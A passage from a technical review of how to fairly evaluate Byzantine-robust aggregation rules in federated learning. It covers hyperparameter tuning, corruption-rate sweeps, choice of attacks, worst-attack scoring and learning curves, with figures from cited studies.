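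Wen and colleagues then tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, by varying one setting at a time and repeating until no change helped. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW, and for the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. The 1.1 figure is less certain because they extrapolated the settings for that size from smaller models instead of running the full search.

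Giving every method the same settings would not have solved the problem. Weight decay, for example, pulls the model's parameters towards zero. Its best value was about 0.6 for Lion, another optimiser, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using either value for both would handicap one of them.

This evidence applies to aggregation rules by analogy. It is most relevant to small differences, such as when a robust rule loses one point on clean data or gains two under a mild fault. Better tuning could plausibly remove or reverse differences of that size, but it could not protect averaging from an attack that reverses the mean.

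### The robust rule's own parameters

Parameters that only robust rules have, such as the trimmed mean's share, Krum's f and the radius of centered clipping, need to be tuned differently from the learning rate, because a search on clean data may choose values that remove the protection. The trimmed mean with a share of zero is the ordinary mean, and so is centered clipping with one pass and a radius larger than every update's distance from the reference point. When honest devices hold different data, averaging is often the most accurate choice on clean data, so a search will tend to select these values.

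The experimenter should choose the level of protection in advance, based on an assumption such as "at most one fifth of the devices are corrupted", and tune only the remaining settings on clean data. The assumption should stay the same when the true corruption rate changes, because a real server would not detect the change.

A mismatch between the parameter and the attack is informative. Mitra and colleagues ran Krum with f = 1 among four airlines while two of them attacked, and it was the only rule tested that withstood the attack. The way the airlines attacked probably helped Krum. With four updates and f = 1, Krum scores each update by the distance to its nearest neighbour. The two attackers each multiplied their own update by −10, which made the distance between their updates ten times larger. If they had sent identical vectors, both would have scored zero, the lowest possible score,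 and Krum would have chosen one of them (unless two honest updates were also identical).

Parameters can also make two rules identical. With four updates, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end averages the middle two, and so does the median. Mitra and colleagues attribute the nearly equal results to this equivalence. Treating the two rules' failures as independent would count the same evidence twice.

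Some parameters depend on others. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the right clipping radius depends on how much the updates vary, which depends on momentum. They tested radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five clipping passes, and accuracy was stable across all nine combinations. They ran these tests without momentum, so the result may not hold when momentum is high.

Extra parameters also make an equal tuning budget harder to define. Suppose an experimenter tries five learning rates for the mean, and five learning rates with three radii each for centered clipping. Centered clipping gets 15 trials and the mean gets five, although both searches cover the learning rate equally well. Trying 15 learning rates for the mean equalises the number of trials but searches the mean's learning rate much more finely. Either choice is defensible as long as the report states it. A good compromise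 is to give both rules the same number of trials and check that the mean's result stopped improving well before the last trial.

### Coarse grids and winners at the edge

Li and colleagues chose the step size for each experiment from 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Searching this grid takes little compute, but two of its three values are at the edge. If 0.005 gives the best result, an even smaller value might do better. If an edge value is best for one method and the middle value is best for the other, the two methods have been tuned unequally, even though both used the same grid.

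The grid's spacing also matters, because neighbouring values differ by a factor of ten, whereas the theoretical corrections in the example with 25 devices were factors of about 2 to 6. If the best learning rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid values on a logarithmic scale, and tuning selects the nearest grid value, then a shift by a factor of 2.4 changes the selected value in only 39% of cases, and a shift by a factor of 6 in 78%. An experimenter who tunes separately on clean and corrupted data with such a grid may select the same value both times and wrongly conclude that the best learning rate has not changed.

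The wording "for each experiment" could also mean one step size per method or a new one for every attack. Li and colleagues report each method's lowest accuracy over four attacks. With the geometric median on CIFAR-10, one older method reached 69.6% when the corrupted devices reversed the sign of their messages but 42.9% under a different attack. If both results used the same step size, the lower figure is the accuracy to expect from that choice. If the step size was tuned separately for each attack, even 42.9% may be too optimistic, because in practice it must be set in advance.

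For both rules, the search should continue until the best value has a worse neighbour on each side. Schmidt and colleagues instead ran 50 random trials, narrowed the search to the range that contained the best fifth, and ran 25 more. This improves the resolution, but it can't find a good value outside the original range.

Careful researchers can reach different rankings because they tuned over different ranges. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Muon beat a competitor called Mars, whereas a concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches. Wen and colleagues also generally preferred higher learning rates, between 0.004 and 0.008 for their models with 520 million parameters, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001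 to 0.002 for their larger models and carried some of these values over from smaller ones. This is one side's explanation, but it is a good reason to check the search range in any comparison before looking at the ranking.

### Validation data that the server would not have

All four protocols need a validation score, which experimenters normally compute on clean data. A server in a federated system may have no such data, since the examples stay on the devices. It can instead use a public dataset that resembles the devices' data, run a pilot with trusted devices, or have the devices score each candidate model on held-out examples.

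Corrupted devices can falsify these scores. Suppose eight devices report the accuracy of two learning rates. The six honest devices measure 80% for the first and 60% for the second, while the two corrupted ones report 0% and 100%. The average scores are 60% and 70%, so the server picks the worse learning rate. The median scores are 80% and 60%, so a server using the median picks the better one. But when devices differ, a median, like any robust rule, may ignore a few honest hospitals whose patients need a different setting.

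Wrong labels in the validation data can make tuning less reliable even when the errors aren't deliberate. Suppose a task has two classes and a quarter of the validation labels are flipped at random. A model with true accuracy a then scores, on average, 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a. The average scores still rank the settings in the same order, but the differences between them are halved, so random variation is more likely to lead to the wrong choice of setting.

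An experiment that tunes on clean validation data assumes the server has a trusted sample. Some servers do, but they could also use the sample to check updates directly, and anyone reporting the comparison should mention this.

Using the test data to make choices is a different kind of leakage. Mitra and colleagues trained every model for 50 rounds and reported the round with the best score on the test set. Reporting the highest accuracy, as Pillutla and colleagues also did, inflates the score more for a method whose accuracy fluctuates more. Mitra and colleagues argue that the comparison is unbiased because they fixed all other settings beforehand and applied the same selection to every method, but this is only partly convincing. If accuracy fluctuated independently from round to round, the best of 50 rounds would exceed the average by about 2.2 points for a method with a standard deviation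 of one point, and by about 0.4 for a method with a standard deviation of 0.2. The real gains are smaller because successive rounds resemble each other. Choosing the round on a separate validation set would have avoided the problem.

The bias is too small to explain the study's largest differences. Under averaging, the attacker's hidden trigger made the model miss 94.9% of imminent engine failures, and Krum reduced this share about tenfold. But the choice of round could change the ranking of methods that are less than a point apart.

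### Choosing a winner on a seed and then reporting that seed

A setting can win a search because it is good or because it was lucky with one seed. If the final average includes that seed, some of the luck stays in the result. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge this problem in part of their study. They compared several strengths of FedProx, a method that keeps each device's model close to the shared one, on seed 42 alone, then ran the winner on seeds 43 and 44 and reported the average of all three. They did the same for several ways of weighting the devices. They call the resulting averages optimistic and note that separate seeds for selection and evaluation would have been better.

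Suppose four equally good settings are compared on seed 42, and their results vary independently with standard deviation s. The best result will exceed the true average by about 1.03s on average. Averaging it with results from two new seeds leaves a third of this excess, or 0.34s. The excess is smaller if the seed raises all four results together, because a shared increase does not affect which setting wins. It grows with the number of settings, so a rule with more parameters to tune gains more. If the final average leaves out seed 42 and uses three new seeds, the expected excess is zero.

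This problem did not affect the study's comparison of robust rules. Mitra and colleagues fixed the parameters of Krum and the trimmed mean without a search and ran every combination of rule and attack with five seeds. All the rules used the same optimiser settings, including a learning rate of 0.001.

Schmidt and colleagues also tuned on one seed but repeated the winning setting with ten. They accept that the search will sometimes pick a setting that was just lucky, and argue that this reflects practice, because tuning a method with ten seeds would take too much compute for most users. That justifies choosing the setting from one seed, but it doesn't justify counting the lucky run in the final average, although that run would have much less weight among ten seeds than among three.

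### Using more than one protocol

An experimenter can use both shared and separate tuning on clean data with a single search, if both rules are run over the same grid of learning rates. The robust rule's results then include one at its own best learning rate and one at the mean's. If the two results are close, the objection to borrowed settings is weak. If they are far apart, a prospective user can judge from the difference how much work it would take to replace the mean with the robust rule.

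The remaining doubt concerns corrupted data. In *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020) designed a test for a company that tunes an optimiser once and keeps the settings as new data arrive. They tune on part of a dataset, train on all of it with the same settings, and check whether the ranking changes. An experimenter can test the effect of corruption similarly, by tuning at ρ = 0 and comparing the rules at higher rates with the same settings.

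To help explain the result of this test, the experimenter trains both rules again at the highest corruption rate, using learning rates about three times lower and three times higher than the chosen ones. This range covers most of the theoretical shift in the example with 25 devices. If the robust rule leads at every combination of learning rates, the learning rate is unlikely to be the reason for its lead. If averaging catches up at one of them, the robust rule's advantage depends on the server's operator not knowing which learning rate to use. That can still be a real advantage, because most operators won't know.

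## How should the corruption rate and the attack be varied?

Once both rules have their settings, an experimenter can run a sweep, a series of experiments that differ only in the corruption rate. A sweep shows where the robust rule begins to help, how quickly each rule loses accuracy and where each one fails, none of which a test at one rate can show. For example, Yin and colleagues divided MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, among 40 machines, two of which (5%) trained on wrong labels. A linear classifier trained with averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without corruption and 76.8% with it. Under the same corruption, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. This is good evidence that two machines sending moderate updates can damage the average, but it doesn't show whether the median would be worth using at 1% or would still work at 30%.

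### The shape that theory predicts

Suppose that each of m machines holds n training examples from the same source, and that a share ρ of the machines can send anything. Yin and colleagues prove a limit for problems whose loss curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Whatever rule the server uses, it cannot guarantee an error of smaller order than

ρ/√n + 1/√(nm) = (1/√n) × (ρ + 1/√m).

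The error is the distance between the learned parameters and the best possible ones. The factor 1/√n is the typical error of one machine's estimate. In the brackets, 1/√m is the noise left after averaging and ρ is the effect of corruption. The bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved also has one term for each.

With 100 machines, 1/√m = 0.1. The theory does not determine whether both terms have the same constant factor, but if they do, the error relative to clean training is (ρ + 0.1)/0.1 = 1 + 10ρ.

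| Corruption rate | Corrupted machines out of 100 | Error relative to clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 40 | 5.0 |

The error rises linearly with the corruption rate ρ. It reaches double its value at ρ = 0 when ρ is 1/√m, where m is the number of machines. This rate is about 32% for 10 machines, 10% for 100 and about 3% for 1,000, so a sweep with 1,000 machines needs more points at low rates than a sweep with 10. More examples per machine reduce the error by the same factor at every corruption rate, so they don't change the rate at which it doubles.

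Some rules can depart from this line. The trimmed mean reaches the best possible order if β, the share it cuts at each end, is at least ρ and not many times larger. But its error bound depends on β, not on ρ. With 100 machines and β fixed at 20%, the formula gives 3.0 at every rate from zero to 20%, and above 20% the guarantee no longer holds. Resetting β to match each rate gives a curve closer to the sloping line.

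The median's bound has an extra term of order 1/n, which is small only when each machine has plenty of data. With 100 machines and 25 examples each, the ideal clean error, 1/√(nm), is 0.02 and the extra term, 1/n, is 0.04, or twice as large. With 10,000 examples each, the extra term is a tenth of the ideal clean error. Two studies could therefore disagree about the median on clean data just because they gave the machines different amounts of data.

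These formulas can help space the points of a sweep, but they do not predict accuracy, because they omit constants and assume that all machines draw data from the same source. Classification accuracy can also stay flat while the parameter error grows, then fall quickly once the model starts to confuse classes.

### Which rates to include

A sweep of corruption rates should start at zero, with the robust rule in use. It should then include a few low rates, because these are the most plausible in a large deployment and because which rule performs better may change there. The next rates should cover the range the study claims to address, and the last should fall on both sides of the limits in the robust rule's guarantee.

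Finding those limits takes some care, because a convergence theorem may require much more than ρ < 1/2. For the median, Yin and colleagues require

ρ + √(d × log(1 + nmLD) / (m(1 − ρ))) + 0.4748 × S/√n < 1/2,

where d is the number of model parameters, S measures how lopsided the gradients are, L describes how quickly they can change and D is the width of the region searched. Take 100 machines with 100 examples each, LD = 1 and S = 1, its lowest possible value. With a single parameter, the condition holds up to ρ = 12%. With three parameters it fails even at ρ = 0, because the second term alone is 0.53. The median may still work well in such cases, but this theorem does not cover them. For a neural network, the more useful marks are usually the breakdown point and the rule's own setting, such as β for the trimmed mean or f for Krum.

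If 100 machines all take part in every round and the trimmed mean cuts 20% at each end, a reasonable set of corruption rates is 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 25, 45 and 55%. The 20% rate matches the trimming share and 25% exceeds it, while 45% and 55% lie on either side of the median's breakdown point. A shorter list may be wiser when runs take a lot of compute, because each added rate requires more runs and makes it more likely that some rule wins by chance.

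The point with a corruption rate above one half tests whether the attack is strong enough. No rule of the kind described so far can withstand every attack at that rate, so if accuracy stays high, the attack is probably too weak to reveal much at lower rates either. This check does not apply when the server has trusted data of its own, because it can then recognise good updates even when they are in the minority.

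A sweep can also include corruption rates at which one robust rule's guarantee holds and another's doesn't. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedLAW, which learns how much weight to give each device, and tests it with 200 devices, of which 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% are malicious. It compares FedLAW with rules including Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then combines the values closest to the median for each parameter. With n devices and f attackers, Bulyan's guarantee requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so with 200 devices it covers at most 49 attackers (24.5%), which excludes the 30% and 40% settings. FedLAW's guarantee requires only n ≥ 2f + 2, which holds even with 80 attackers (40%).

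At 40% corruption, with wrong labels on CIFAR-10, Bulyan reached 62.2% accuracy, the best of the existing rules, and FedLAW reached 70.5%. Bulyan can evidently work outside its guarantee against this attack. But its standard procedure can't run with f = 80, because it would keep only n − 2f = 40 updates and then have to discard 160 values per parameter. A run at this rate needs a smaller f or a modified procedure, and readers need to know which was used. The comparison at 20%, where both guarantees hold, is the fairer test of the two designs.

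### The corruption rate in each round

When the server samples devices, the nominal corruption rate is the share of corrupted devices in the whole population, and the realised rate is their share in one round's sample. If a server samples s devices from a large population, the chance that exactly j of them are corrupted is

C(s, j) × ρʲ × (1 − ρ)ˢ⁻ʲ,

where C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j devices out of s.

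With ten devices per round and ρ = 1/4, an average of 2.5 devices are corrupted, and the binomial probability that at least five are corrupted is 7.8%. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the corrupted fraction therefore reaches or exceeds the median's breakdown point of 1/2 about 156 times, even though ρ is well below it.

| Devices per round | Chance that at least half are corrupted, at ρ = 1/4 | Expected number of such rounds in 2,000 |
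|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8% | 156 |
| 50 | 0.012% | 0.24 |
| 100 | less than 0.00001% | 0.0001 |

With 50 devices per round, about one run in five includes at least one overwhelmed round. This may be why a few of Pillutla and colleagues' runs with 10 or 50 devices diverged. With 100 devices per round, overwhelmed rounds practically disappear, and the realised corruption rate stays between about 17% and 33% in most rounds. The damage from an overwhelmed round depends on the attack. An enormous update can destroy the model at once, while a mild one may only set training back by a few rounds.

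Sampling has the opposite effect at low rates. With ten devices per round and ρ = 1%, about 90% of rounds contain no corrupted device, and nearly all the others contain one, a realised rate of 10%. A rule may then look robust to 1% corruption because most rounds are clean, as averaging probably did in the Shakespeare experiment.

Some experiments remove this variation by fixing the number of attackers. In *FUSE*, the server samples ten honest devices and the experimenters add four corrupted ones to every attacked round, so the realised rate is always 4/14, or 28.6%. If the server instead drew 14 devices at random from a population with the same corruption rate, at least half would be corrupted in about 7% of rounds. The fixed design tests the rule cleanly at one realised rate but leaves out the rounds in which a robust rule is most likely to fail. A report should state how the experiment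 chose the attackers and, if it sampled them, how often the realised rate exceeded the rule's limit.

### Few devices, unequal data and the number the rule knows

With few devices, only a few corruption rates are possible. Four hospitals, for example, allow only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If a program takes 10% of four and rounds down, it corrupts no hospital, and the run labelled as attacked is clean. Rounding down can also disable a defence. A trimmed mean set to cut 5% from each end of 14 updates should drop 0.7 of an update from each end, but if the program rounds down, it drops none and computes the ordinary mean. Counts such as "one of four" are safer labels for the points of a sweep, with the percentage added.

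A sweep over corruption rates also depends on whether the rate is measured by device count or data weight. Suppose one of ten hospitals holds 46% of the data and the other nine hold 6% each. An experimenter who corrupts two hospitals at random will corrupt 12% of the weight in 80% of draws and 52% in the other 20%. If each seed has its own draw, the corrupted hospitals will hold a majority of the weight in one run out of five on average. The mean of five such runs then describes neither situation. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the corrupted hospitals in advance and reporting separate results with and without the large one.

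Sampling makes it harder for the server to set f, the number of corrupted updates that a rule such as Krum should tolerate. With ten updates, Krum's guarantee allows f = 3 at most. At ρ = 1/4, the server samples four or more corrupted devices in 22% of rounds, and Krum's guarantee does not cover those rounds.

The server in *FUSE* knows the number of attackers, even when there are none, so its clean accuracy does not show the effect of unnecessary protection. A separate test on MNIST, with one seed, measured this effect by keeping the assumed number of attackers at four while the true number fell from four to zero. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal that the screening had used its spare rejections on honest devices. The share of those devices' influence that the screening retained fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. The system gives a device more influence when the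 model serves it poorly, so unnecessary rejections could hurt the devices that the system tries to help.

A sweep over corruption rates can give the rule the same assumed number of corrupted inputs throughout its main series, and the true number at each rate in a second series. If the two series give similar results, the rule doesn't depend much on having the right number. If they differ, only the main series shows what an operator who doesn't know the true number can expect.

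### Why one attack cannot establish robustness

The CIFAR-10 results in *FUSE* show how much performance depends on the attack. They come from five seeds, with four attackers and ten honest devices in each attacked round. Every device multiplied its update by its current loss, so the figures may differ from those of ordinary federated training.

| Attack | Mean | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
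| None | 77.0% | 70.6% | 63.7% |
| Reversed honest average | 76.5% | 59.7% | 44.7% |
| Random noise | 13.8% (three seeds) | 79.5% | 60.2% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 63.4% | 39.3% | 22.2% |
| Min-Max (an outlier limited by the distances between honest updates) | 14.8% (four seeds) | 13.4% | 61.6% |

In a study that tested only random noise, the trimmed mean would look far better than averaging. Averaging would lead by 17 points if the only attack were the reversed average, and both rules would fail if it were Min-Max. Each result would be correct for its attack, but none would justify a general claim about robustness. The trimmed mean probably scored higher under noise than without an attack by chance, because the standard deviations are large (18 points for its clean runs).

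As in the example with four airlines, how well averaging works depends on whether the attackers change the direction of the mean. Here the reversed updates only shortened the mean to 43% of its honest length. Another attack in the same experiments reversed the honest average and tripled it. This reversed the mean, and none of the runs with averaging completed training.

An attack that multiplies the honest average by −λ reverses the mean when the corruption rate ρ exceeds 1/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 25% for λ = 3 and about 9% for λ = 10. The rate at which averaging fails in a sweep may therefore reflect the strength of the attack more than the properties of averaging. For some attacks, the strength is also calculated from the number of attackers, so raising the corruption rate changes the strength too. In both cases, the experimenter should report the strength used at each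 rate.

A useful set of attacks tests different weaknesses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify attacks by what the attacker controls and knows, such as the training data, the honest updates or the server's defence. Their catalogue, together with the attacks described above, suggests the following list:

| Attack | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | whether the rule can cope with faulty data that produce moderate updates |
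| Random noise | whether it limits large, uncoordinated errors |
| Reversed updates | whether training keeps moving in the right direction |
| Small coordinated shifts | whether the rule protects the model only from updates that look unusual |
| Copies of one honest update | whether one device can become overrepresented when the devices' data differ |
| An attack designed for the rule | how well the rule withstands an attacker who knows it |
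| A hidden trigger | whether the rule prevents damage that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal |

An attack designed for the rule under test is especially informative, because a standard list may miss that rule's main weakness. FUSE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9% under the worst of the seven standard attacks, but fell to 65.6% when its designers built an attack that its screening would accept. A study that introduces a rule should include such an attack, and should test the standard rule against equally serious attacks.

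The number of experiments grows quickly when every attack is tested against every defence. Zhang and colleagues built a common benchmark because researchers had usually evaluated defences separately, with few attacks and inconsistent settings. It has 15 attacks and 17 defences, or 255 pairs, and supports three training algorithms. Running every pair in eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and data split would take 2,040 experiments, even without repeating any with new seeds or varying the corruption rate. Researchers running a smaller study can reasonably choose one attack for each weakness, provided they choose before seeing the results.

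### Datasets and other common pitfalls

The choice of dataset can also make a test weak. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on federated learning defences and identified six pitfalls in their experiments.

| Pitfall | How common it was |
|---|---|
| A dataset on which attacks do little damage | about 30% used only MNIST |
| Devices with similar data | about 50% gave all devices data from the same distribution |
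| Slow training | about 40% used FedSGD, in which each device sends one gradient per round |
| A narrow range of deployments | only 24% tested a large population from which the server samples |
| Weak attacks | about 40% relied on simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels |
| Results for the whole federation only | only 4% evaluated models for individual devices |

To measure the effect of the dataset, Khan and colleagues trained models with the trimmed mean while 20% of the devices were malicious. The attack reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10, so testing only on MNIST would have made the rule look highly robust.

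The comparison is persuasive as a warning, but it does not isolate the effect of dataset difficulty, because the two tasks also used different models and training settings. MNIST is also vulnerable under some conditions. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same type of attack reduced MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. In their own experiment, with 50 rounds of federated averaging, accuracy fell from 98% to 96%, somewhat more than the "less than 1%" they give elsewhere. They attribute the smaller drop than in the earlier experiment to faster training, which leaves the attacker less time.

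The spread of data across devices had a similar effect. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 88% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, when the devices' data differed moderately and 86% when they differed strongly. One attack reduced these accuracies to 80% and 59%, and a stronger attack reduced accuracy on the strongly differing data to 51%. When honest updates are far apart, a corrupted one is harder to distinguish from them.

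Running the standard rule in every cell helps show whether the robust rule protected the model or the dataset was just easy. If the trimmed mean and averaging both lose less than a point on MNIST, the result is no evidence that the trimmed mean protected the model. If averaging fails and the trimmed mean doesn't, the trimmed mean has made a difference, even on an easy task.

### Do high rates and fixed attackers exaggerate the danger?

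A test can also make the attacker unrealistically strong. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that much research does this, for example by assuming that 20% to 50% of devices are malicious, that a fixed number of them take part in every round, or that they can see the honest devices' current updates. Breaking into devices costs money, and a server that samples at random will leave out most of the attacker's devices in any round.

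In their example, the server samples ten of 100 devices per round. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious devices into a round. This calculation treats the ten draws as independent. If the server cannot pick the same device twice in a round, the attacker would still need 69.

Another of their examples is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, when the server samples a tenth of the devices, but this is the chance that one particular device is sampled in all five. An attacker with ten of the 100 devices has at least one in the sample in about 67% of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

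Chen and colleagues tested attacks that plant hidden triggers, with random participation, at most 10% malicious devices, uneven data and unreliable connections. Several attacks that had looked strong under ideal conditions became weaker or less stable, and some noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. Others still worked well on images and text. More attackers did not always make an attack more effective, which is another reason to test several rates. But these experiments used averaging without any defence, so they can't show whether realistic conditions change the ranking of robust and standard rules. They also changed several conditions at once, so the weakening can't be attributed to the corruption rate alone.

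Khan and colleagues tested low corruption rates by training a language model on posts from about 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, with 50 users per round. At 20% corruption, which would require control of some 60,000 devices, the attack did considerable damage to averaging. It had no effect below 5% according to one passage of the paper, or below 2% according to another. At 2%, about 64% of rounds would still include at least one attacker, so rounds without attackers cannot fully explain the lack of effect. The attack was probably too mild to matter when only one device in 50 sent it. Averaging withstood this attack at low rates, but that does not show it is safe at those rates, because one device can still move a mean by any amount. Khan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an attack on averaging had some effect at 0.01% on other datasets.

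The case against high rates is strongest for phones, where an attacker would have to compromise many thousands of devices. It is much weaker for hospitals, since one faulty member in a group of six already gives a rate of 17%. High rates could also arise by accident, because a defective software update could affect every device of one model at once.

Fixed participation can also overstate or understate the danger of an attack. It makes a hidden trigger easier to maintain, because the attacker never misses a round. But it can also make a robust rule look better than it is, because the number of attackers never exceeds what the rule can withstand. For a system that samples devices, the main results should come from random participation at plausible rates. Higher rates with fixed attackers are useful as a stress test, as long as the report doesn't present them as the expected danger.

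### Scoring the worst attack

After testing several attacks, an experimenter may want one figure for each rule. The average over attacks is a poor choice, because adding several harmless attacks to the list raises it. A worst-attack score uses the lowest accuracy instead, but there are two ways to calculate it when each attack has several seeds. An invented example with two seeds shows the difference:

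| | Attack A | Attack B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Seed 2 | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Averaging over seeds first gives 70% for each attack, so the worst-attack score is 70%. Taking the minimum within each seed first gives 60% for each seed, so the score is 60%. On the same complete set of runs, the second method never gives a higher score than the first. The two agree when the same attack is the worst for every seed.

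The two scores correspond to different attackers. The 70% score applies to an attacker who must choose one attack before training, without knowing how the random choices will turn out. The 60% score applies to an attacker who can choose the most damaging attack for each run. *FUSE* uses the second, more cautious score. On CIFAR-10, the method's lowest average for any attack was 77.7%, and its seed-wise score was 73.9%. FLTrust, a competing method that compares updates with one computed from trusted data, scored 43.8% by both calculations. FUSE therefore led by 34 points by the first calculation and 30 by the second, so the choice did not affect the conclusion in this case.

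Taking the minimum over attacks for each seed, rather than after averaging over seeds, could decide a close comparison, because a minimum reflects bad luck as well as strong attacks. Suppose seven attacks are equally harmful and their results vary independently with standard deviation s. The lowest of the seven will be about 1.35s below the true average. Averaging these minima over more seeds makes the score more precise but does not remove the shortfall. If the experimenter first averages five seeds for each attack, the expected shortfall is only about 0.6s, and it shrinks as the number of seeds grows. Variable results therefore lower a rule's seed-wise score, and both scores tend to fall as more attacks are added. Either score is comparable between two rules only if both are tested with the same attacks and the same number of seeds.

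Failed runs can distort the score much more. *FUSE* stops a run that meets a preset criterion for collapse and leaves it out of the averages, but it reports how many seeds finished. On EMNIST, the trimmed mean has a worst-attack score of 37.1%, although its average under Min-Max is only 25.5%. This would be impossible if every run had finished. The Min-Max average uses the three seeds that finished under that attack, whereas the worst-attack score uses the two that finished under all seven attacks. Leaving out the failed runs raised the score by more than taking the minimum lowered it.

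Most of the missing runs belong to the methods compared with FUSE, so omitting those runs probably made FUSE's lead look smaller. Averaging has no worst-attack score because all of its runs collapsed under the tripled reversal. A better convention is to count a collapsed run at the accuracy of random guessing. If three runs reach 80% and two collapse on a ten-class task, the average is (3 × 80 + 2 × 10)/5 = 52%, whereas leaving out the failures would give 80%.

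## What do learning curves show when one rule needs more iterations?

Each accuracy in a sweep is measured at one point in training, and the rules might rank differently at another point. A learning curve plots accuracy or error against training progress. It shows how fast the model improves under a given rule and how good it is once it stops improving, and a rule can do well on one and badly on the other.

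### Speed and final error

Pillutla and colleagues prove a bound for the geometric median that separates speed from final error. Suppose that each device takes N local steps in every round. After T rounds, with high probability, the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

LΔ₀/2^(T+1) + 8C²hdσ²/(qN).

Here Δ₀ is the squared distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. In the second term, d is the number of parameters, σ² is the noise in the data, h is larger for problems that are harder to optimise, q is a constant below one half, and C grows with the corruption rate. The first term halves each round. The second term does not contain T, so extra rounds cannot lower it, but taking twice as many local steps per round halves it.

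Devices can also remove the floor by doubling their local steps each round. This multiplies the second term by T/2^T, which is about 0.01 after ten rounds. By then, each device has taken 1,023N steps instead of 10N.

The proof assumes that the model is linear in its parameters and fitted by least squares, that all devices draw data from the same source, and that the server computes the geometric median exactly. It also requires about 700 devices per round in Pillutla and colleagues' example of a very long run at a corruption rate of 25%, whereas their main experiments used 100 or fewer. The bound is therefore a guide to the shape of a learning curve, but it does not predict the accuracies they measured.

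In this invented example, the ranking of two rules reverses as the number of rounds grows. After t rounds, the fast rule's error is 100 × 0.5ᵗ + 4, where the first term halves each round as in the theorem, and the slow rule's error is 100 × 0.8ᵗ + 1.

| Round | Fast rule | Slow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 33.8 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The slow rule's error is almost five times the fast rule's at round 5, but a quarter of the fast rule's at round 50. Both measurements are correct, but only the errors at round 50 are close to the final ones.

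The two properties can also get worse together. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, study gradient descent with a robust rule whose error has the coefficient κ described earlier (they write it as ν). After T rounds, the excess loss is at most

(1 − ημ(1 − κB²))ᵀ × (starting excess loss) + κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)).

The learning rate is η, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. G measures how much the honest devices' gradients differ when their average is zero, and B, as before, measures how much further they spread apart as the average grows. When ημ = 0.1 and B = 0, the first term falls by 10% per round and takes 44 rounds to shrink a hundredfold. With the same ημ but κB² = 0.5, it falls by 5% per round and takes 90 rounds, and the floor is twice as high.

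The learning rate appears only in the first term of the bound, so a rule whose learning rate is too low looks worse in a short run even though its floor is unchanged. The bound assumes that devices compute exact gradients. With random batches, a high learning rate usually also raises the floor, because each step adds more noise to the parameters.

In the simulations in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the error under the median and the trimmed mean fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The remaining error was larger when the data had extreme noise or some workers were corrupted.

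### How recent work reports the two

Theoretical papers on faster robust training now often list speed and final error separately. Gaucher and colleagues compare gradient descent with accelerated methods, which use earlier steps to make faster progress. For each method they give the final error and the corrupted share that its guarantee tolerates. The necessary number of rounds depends on the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. For a condition number of 100, their formulas give these orders of magnitude:

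| Method | Rounds needed | Final error relative to gradient descent | Corrupted share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100 | 1 | 1/100 |
| An earlier accelerated method | 10 | 10 | 1/100,000 |
| The accelerated method of Gaucher and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 1/1,000 |

The formulas omit constants and assume worst-case data, so the last column does not predict where a method would fail in practice. But it does show something that a plot of speed alone would not. The new method reaches the same final error as gradient descent in far fewer rounds, but its guarantee covers only about a tenth as much corruption.

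Their experiments with a linear classifier on MNIST agree qualitatively with this. Gradient descent was much slower than the alternatives but withstood more corruption than the accelerated methods. With 40 honest devices and one attacker, the training loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts.

Li and colleagues' work on compressed communication also lists the number of rounds and the best attainable accuracy in separate columns. The best attainable accuracy is the same for both of their methods, with a floor proportional to κ times the spread of the honest gradients. When the slowest term dominates, halving the length of the remaining gradient takes up to 16 times as many rounds with the basic method and up to eight times as many with the variance-reduced version. Readers need both columns because the final accuracy doesn't show this difference in speed, and the speed alone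 might lead them to expect a lower floor from the faster version.

### Rounds, messages, gradients and seconds

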